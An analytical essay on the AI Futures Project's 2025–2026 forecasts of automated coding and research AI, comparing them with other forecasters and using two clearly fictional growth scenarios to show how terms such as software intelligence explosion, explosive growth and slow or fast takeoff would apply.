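Until mid-2026, the AI Futures Project used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AC would require. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has two large weaknesses. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow super-exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can change the forecast enormously.

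They therefore added two other methods. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

time to AC = doubling time × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

where *u* is today's uplift and *U* is the uplift at AC. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows what happens if one of these estimates changes.

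| Estimate changed | Doublings needed | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| uplift of 32 at AC | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| uplift of 4 today | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| uplift of 1.2 today | 6.6 | May 2029 |

All the alternatives come from evidence the group considered. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April, while METR found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downwards. The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from two Anthropic surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, after a correction for an unusually strong model. Part of the rise could come from a change in method, because the first survey covered 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and reported a median, while the second reported a geometric mean.

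The third method uses revenue. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index, so the authors extend that curve to the revenue they expect a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and the authors assumed that annual growth would slow to between fivefold and sevenfold.

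The August version also accounts for a company having to train a new model before it benefits from most software improvements. This delay, of the kind Ord emphasises, made simulated takeoffs somewhat slower. The August version still leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips, which would make takeoffs faster. The authors adjust for this by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, capped some simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years, and gave a quarter of them a minimum of six months to allow for unknown delays.

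### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The table lists the group's main forecasts, which are medians unless marked otherwise. The superhuman coder in the first row is similar to AC but somewhat more capable.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion: 2028 | superhuman coder: 2030 | first forecast |
| December 2025 | AC: late 2029 | AC: early 2032 | a new model, after corrections to the old one and evidence that AI was helping programmers less than expected |
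| April 2026 | AC: mid-2028 | AC: mid-2030 | faster progress in coding agents |
| August 2026 | AC: November 2027 | AC: January 2030 | uplift and revenue added; progress closer to the pace of *AI 2027* |
| November 2026 | SAR: likely in 2027 | SAR: likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April change. Time horizons had kept growing rapidly, and Anthropic's coding tool was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers whom the group respected also kept predicting automated research sooner than the group did.

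Between December and August, both men's medians for AC moved about two years earlier. Lifland remained very uncertain, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead's median was January 2029.

The November forecast is harder to compare with the earlier ones because it concerns SAR, a more demanding milestone. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. This implies a short takeoff. If SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 40% chance, TED-AI follows before the end of the year in two-thirds of the cases where SAR arrives in 2027. If SAR is also equally likely to arrive at any point in the year and the gap between them is always the same, that gap is about four months.

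Lifland and colleagues got to the November date by several routes:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
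| Use Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The date projected by the third method depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in about February 2028. An S-shaped curve, which rises fastest in the middle, reaches 99% by about June 2027. The group's estimate, based on data on several levels of automation, falls between those dates.

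The last method is the least convincing. The group took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a factor by November. Out of 10,000 simulated futures, fewer than 400 would match, and the February date comes from those few. Relying on them would be reasonable if the model were right and the world were one of its fast cases, but such an unlikely result is also evidence that the model is wrong. The group looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast became slower.

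### Other forecasters, other milestones

Several well-known forecasts from late 2026 sound like rival answers to one question, but they concern different abilities.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | "minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
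| Ege Erdil | an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | full automation | median of 2040 |

Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as developing new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports an earlier interview in which he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He raised his 50% estimate for minimal AGI to a provisional 65% on 25 November, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

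Legg's 65% is for minimal AGI, an AI that matches most people. That is far short of TED-AI, so the figure doesn't show that he agrees with the AI Futures Project. Full AGI is a closer equivalent to TED-AI. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and the gap between minimal and full AGI is still three to six years, full AGI arrives between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, which conflicts with a substantial chance of TED-AI before 2028.

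Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. AI's progress in mathematics did a lot to change his mind. AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI models are still much better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research, because companies care more about whether a new method works than whether anyone understands it.

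His forecast is compatible with the group's, because someone could give TED-AI both a 50% chance before 2028 and an 80% chance by 2030.

Erdil, who co-wrote the earlier estimate of explosive growth and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a real disagreement with Kokotajlo. In a conversation recorded by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that AI could make such large gains from a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would mostly disappear once automated research had sped up progress.

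Erdil's two forecasts are consistent. A median of 2040 means a 50% chance of full automation by that year. If an explosion before 2029 accounts for 20 percentage points of this, later or slower routes account for the other 30. Even with a 2040 median, Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Mowshowitz's forecast is the most directly comparable to the November forecast because it uses the same milestone. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. The two forecasts fall on opposite sides of 50%, but a government would have little reason to prepare differently for them.

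Like "singularity", "superintelligence" means different things to different writers, so three people could predict "superintelligence in 2027" and each mean a different system. Patel uses it for AI that matches the best experts in every field. The AI Futures Project calls that TED-AI and treats it as a step before superintelligence. Mowshowitz applies the term even to an SAR.

### Criticisms of the model

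Many of the model's inputs are judgements. Each author chooses parameters and weights each method, so the same model gave medians more than two years apart in August. Kokotajlo took some confidence from the fact that his three methods gave similar dates for AC, although he had estimated the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, except that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results first.

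The forecasters also correct the model's output for what it might have missed. In 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's was December 2028, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. Halstead thought the August model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%. Such corrections are sensible, but they make the final forecast depend even more on judgement.

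The authors switched to uplift partly to answer the objection that the forecast depends on the assumed shape of growth. With time horizons, the same data can give a much earlier date if growth is assumed to be super-exponential. The authors expect uplift to grow somewhat super-exponentially too, but they say this matters much less, which is plausible when the target is only four or five doublings away. However, uplift is harder to measure, and the table of dates for AC shows that uncertainty about today's value alone can move the result by well over a year.

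Tadepalli's main objection to the November forecast is that METR studied the automation of AI research, while the step from SAR to TED-AI may depend on other things, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. METR's result therefore gives people who expect that step to be slow no reason to change their minds. This is a strong objection to the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI but doesn't affect the forecast for SAR.

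He also doubts that AI caused as much of the acceleration as the group assumes. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a major cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown to twice its usual level, overall progress would have been about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Dividing METR's estimate of 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for everything else. Anthropic would have had good reason to run more experiments, because they become more valuable when researchers get more done.

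Reports of very large uplift also have implications that few people would accept. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. Anthropic would also already be close to the SAR milestone. The answers from OpenAI's researchers imply a factor of only about 1.3. But they were comparing the newest AI with GPT-5.2, so this excludes any speedup from the older model, and Tadepalli too expects the true figure to be higher.

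The forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In August, Lifland gave AC only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. Less than three months later, he thought the more difficult SAR milestone would probably arrive that year. The group has long said it would update in both directions, and in 2025 it did move its dates later. Large changes are reasonable if the evidence justifies them, but Mowshowitz thinks much of this evidence was available earlier. AI companies had already described how fast their research was going, and he suspects many people were making changes they should have made months before.

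Since August, all of the group's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some members had already assumed this, but the project's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, so part of the change between early and late forecasts could come from a change in the question. The assumption also limits how well anyone can score the November forecast. If AI companies have kept working at full speed and SAR hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the forecast was probably wrong, but a missed date will show very little if governments or companies have imposed a long pause.

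## One imagined future described in each vocabulary

Forecasters who use different terms usually disagree about the facts as well, so it is hard to tell how much of a dispute is only about words. An invented future settles the facts, leaving only the question of which terms apply. Every growth figure in the two futures below is fictional, and neither future is a forecast.

### Eight invented years

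World output has grown by 3% a year for decades. At the start of year 1, AI takes over all the software research at a leading AI company, whose stock of chips stays the same. Its software quality doubles in 4.5 months, and each of the next eight doublings takes 76% as long as the one before, as in Chan and colleagues' example. The ninth doubling takes 15 days and ends in month 17. After that, some step in the research can't get any shorter, so software quality keeps doubling every 15 days.

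Eth and Davidson use a toy model to explain why doublings might speed up like this. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency requires two papers, so it takes two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. The second doubling requires three papers, because ideas are getting harder to find, but two researchers finish them in a month and a half. Each doubling requires 1.5 times as many papers as the last but has twice as many researchers to write them, so it takes 75% as long. The model sets no limit on how short a doubling can be, so efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

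In the imagined future, economic output lags behind software progress because better software doesn't immediately lead to more factories or robots. Growth then speeds up as machines replace workers, through the feedback loop that Davidson described in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*.

| Year | Growth of output | Output at year's end (start = 1) | Software doublings so far |
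|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.03 | 3 |
| 2 | 4% | 1.07 | 22 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.14 | 40 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.25 | 40 |
| 5 | 18% | 1.47 | 40 |
| 6 | 35% | 1.99 | 40 |
| 7 | 70% | 3.38 | 40 |
| 8 | 110% | 7.10 | 40 |

From year 8, output grows by 110% every year. Software stops at 40 doublings because that is a factor of about 10¹², Forethought's rough estimate of how far software alone could multiply effective compute. At one doubling every 15 days, software reaches that point in month 33. This pace is well within Forethought's theoretical maximum of about 100 times the recent pace, at which the effective compute used in training would double roughly every day.

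### What each term makes of it

The software intelligence explosion happens in years 1 and 2, while economic output grows by 3% and 4%. By month 17, software is improving nine times as fast as it did during the first doubling, so progress that would have taken a year at the earlier rate takes about six weeks. This meets Chan and colleagues' definition, which requires years of progress within months, but not Tadepalli's, because the growth rate stops rising. Anyone who followed only economic statistics would notice almost nothing until software had stopped accelerating.

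A takeoff in capabilities would also be quick. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people alone would need to get from one AI milestone to the next, and then how much AI would speed up the work. If people alone needed three years to reach the next milestone, AI that made research nine times as fast would cut that to four months.

Economists would first call growth explosive in year 6, when it reaches 35%. That is also the first year in which output grows more than ten times as fast as it used to, the rough standard for transformative AI. Both thresholds are reached about four years after the software explosion.

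By Christiano's doubling test, the takeoff is slow. Over years 4 to 7, output multiplies by

1.10 × 1.18 × 1.35 × 1.70 = 2.98

so it more than doubles in four years before year 8, the first year in which it doubles. But the invented path fails the second part of the test that AI Impacts quotes, which requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Output multiplies by 2.3 over years 6 and 7, but it had multiplied by only 1.6 over the eight years before. The same takeoff is therefore slow when measured with one-year and four-year intervals and fast when measured with two-year and eight-year ones.

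In Hanson's vocabulary, a new growth mode has replaced industry. At 110% a year, output doubles about every 11 months, some 25 times faster than at 3% growth, where doubling takes 23.4 years. Each of Hanson's past modes was at least 144 times faster than the one before, and a jump of that size would have cut the doubling time to about two months. The invented jump is smaller, and closer to some formal models that Hanson mentions, in which computers replace most human labour and doubling times fall to "a year or so, or even much less". This mode couldn't last long either. Twenty doublings, more than Hanson found in any past mode, would take 19 years and multiply output by a million.

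Nothing in this future reaches infinity. Software can't double in less than 15 days, and output settles into steady exponential growth. But an observer at the end of year 7, who had just seen growth rise from 35% to 70%, could easily conclude that output was heading to infinity. A hyperbola fitted to those two years gets there about 11 months into year 8, whereas output slightly more than doubles that year. As Ord warned, the conclusion depends on the assumed formula.

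### The same AI with a different economy

In a second invented future, software follows exactly the same path, but output grows by 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8% in years 1 to 6 and then by 110% in year 7 and every year after. This might happen if governments kept robots out of most workplaces until the end of year 6. The best four years before the jump are years 3 to 6, when output multiplies by

1.04 × 1.05 × 1.06 × 1.08 = 1.25

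which is far short of doubling. The takeoff is now fast, even though the AI is identical.

By the end of year 8, the second economy is only about three months behind the first. The important difference is that people get less warning in the second future. In the first, growth rises through 18%, 35% and 70% before reaching 110%. In the second, the last figure before the jump is 8%, which a finance minister might attribute to a good year.

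The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that something like the second future is easy to imagine, because AI might have little effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it. A reply, evidently by Christiano, shows where the boundary lies using a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output.

Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles in one year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1 to 100, which almost doubled the total. A little growth in human output would complete that doubling and make the takeoff just barely slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the total first doubles in one year when AI output rises from 50 to 200. Before that year, the total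 had grown by only about half, so the takeoff is fast.

The reply raises the estimated chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with almost all of it in cases close to this boundary. According to the reply, the takeoff would probably count as fast under some reasonable measures of output and slow under others, depending mostly on how much value they give to AI's research. In the second invented future, accountants would find a four-year doubling before the jump only if they valued year 6 output at 60% more than the official figure and left year 2 unchanged. That is a large correction, but they would be valuing software that had doubled 40 times.

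### What an observer would need

| Term | Quantity measured | Data needed | First future | Second future | When an observer could tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software intelligence explosion | speed of software progress | an AI company's research records | yes, in years 1–2 | yes, in years 1–2 | during year 1 or 2, with access to the records |
| Explosive growth | yearly growth of world output | that year's output and the highest earlier level | from year 6 | from year 7 | after year 6; after year 7 |
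| Slow or fast takeoff | order of a four-year and a one-year doubling of output | yearly output over at least five years | slow | fast | during year 7; after year 7 |
| Growth mode | doubling time of output once it is steady | a long record before the change and several years after it | new mode, 25 times faster | new mode, 25 times faster | around year 10 |
| Singular growth | whether software or output goes to infinity | the shortest possible feedback loop | no | no | as soon as someone knows that the loop has a minimum length |

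The terms that would apply earliest depend on the data that is hardest to get. A company's research records could reveal the software explosion while it was happening, but the company might keep them secret, as Anthropic did with most of the key evidence behind METR's assessment. Figures for world output are public, but they would confirm an explosion in growth only years after AI had made it possible.

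In Li and colleagues' most favourable case, an observer who saw every new idea would still need about seven months to detect the acceleration. Public measurements take longer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024 by comparing two years of progress with the two years before. Its data include a model released in November 2025, 19 months after the change. With a similar delay, outsiders would not learn of the imagined acceleration until about two months after it had ended.

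The growth mode takes longest to recognise because its definition requires a steady rate. At the end of year 8, nobody knows whether growth will stay at 110%, rise to 200% or fall back to 3%. Earlier hints may appear in the fastest-growing part of the economy. For example, if that part already grew by 110% a year while everything else grew by 3%, it would need to be only about 6.5% of output to raise total growth to 10%, as in year 4.

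### Four forecasts in place of one

"The singularity will come by 2030" doesn't specify what grows, which is the first thing *Against the singularity hypothesis* requires of such a claim. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common mistakes, including using the same words to forecast very different things and forecasting what could happen instead of what will happen. Even "by 2030" could mean before that year begins or before it ends.

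Each of the following forecasts is a possible replacement. All run to 31 December 2030 and concern what will happen, so a forecast that fails because governments pause AI is still false.

A forecast of a software intelligence explosion might read, "An independent reviewer with access to an AI company's records will find that the company halved the computing power needed for a fixed result at least ten times within 12 months, with more halvings in the second six months than in the first, and that AI's own research was the main cause." A company that takes 4.5 months per halving manages fewer than three a year. The forecast is false if no company reaches ten, if the halvings don't become more frequent, or if the reviewer finds another main cause. The forecast compares the two six-month periods because progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples,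 the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer, yet software improves about thirtyfold in ten months.

For explosive growth, the forecast could be: "In at least one year, world output at constant prices will be at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, according to World Bank figures." A single statistic is enough to check this, although the figure for 2030 won't appear until 2031. If no year up to and including 2030 reaches the threshold, the forecast is false, however impressive AI has become.

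Someone who expects a slow takeoff could predict that world output in 2030 will be at least twice its 2026 level, without having doubled in any single year. This prediction can fail if growth is too slow or too sudden. If output grows by only 3% in each of 2027 and 2028, it would have to grow by 37% in each of the next two years, so the forecast would already look poor by early 2029.

The fourth forecast is about ability and is the closest to what Vinge meant: "Judges who don't know whose work they are marking will rate a single AI system at least as highly as leading experts in at least 95 of 100 kinds of intellectual work, which a panel will choose in 2027." A forecast about software can't replace this one because, as Ord points out, even an AI system with unlimited effective compute might do poorly in fields where no algorithm can reliably rate the results.

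If year 1 of either invented future were 2027, the forecast about software would come true in mid-2028. The forecasts about explosive growth and a slow takeoff would both be false, because growth in 2030 would be 10% in the first future and 5% in the second, and output would be at most 1.25 times its 2026 level. The figures for software and output don't show whether the forecast about ability would come true. People could disagree about whether a prediction of "the singularity by 2030" had been right, depending on whether they looked at the software or the economy.
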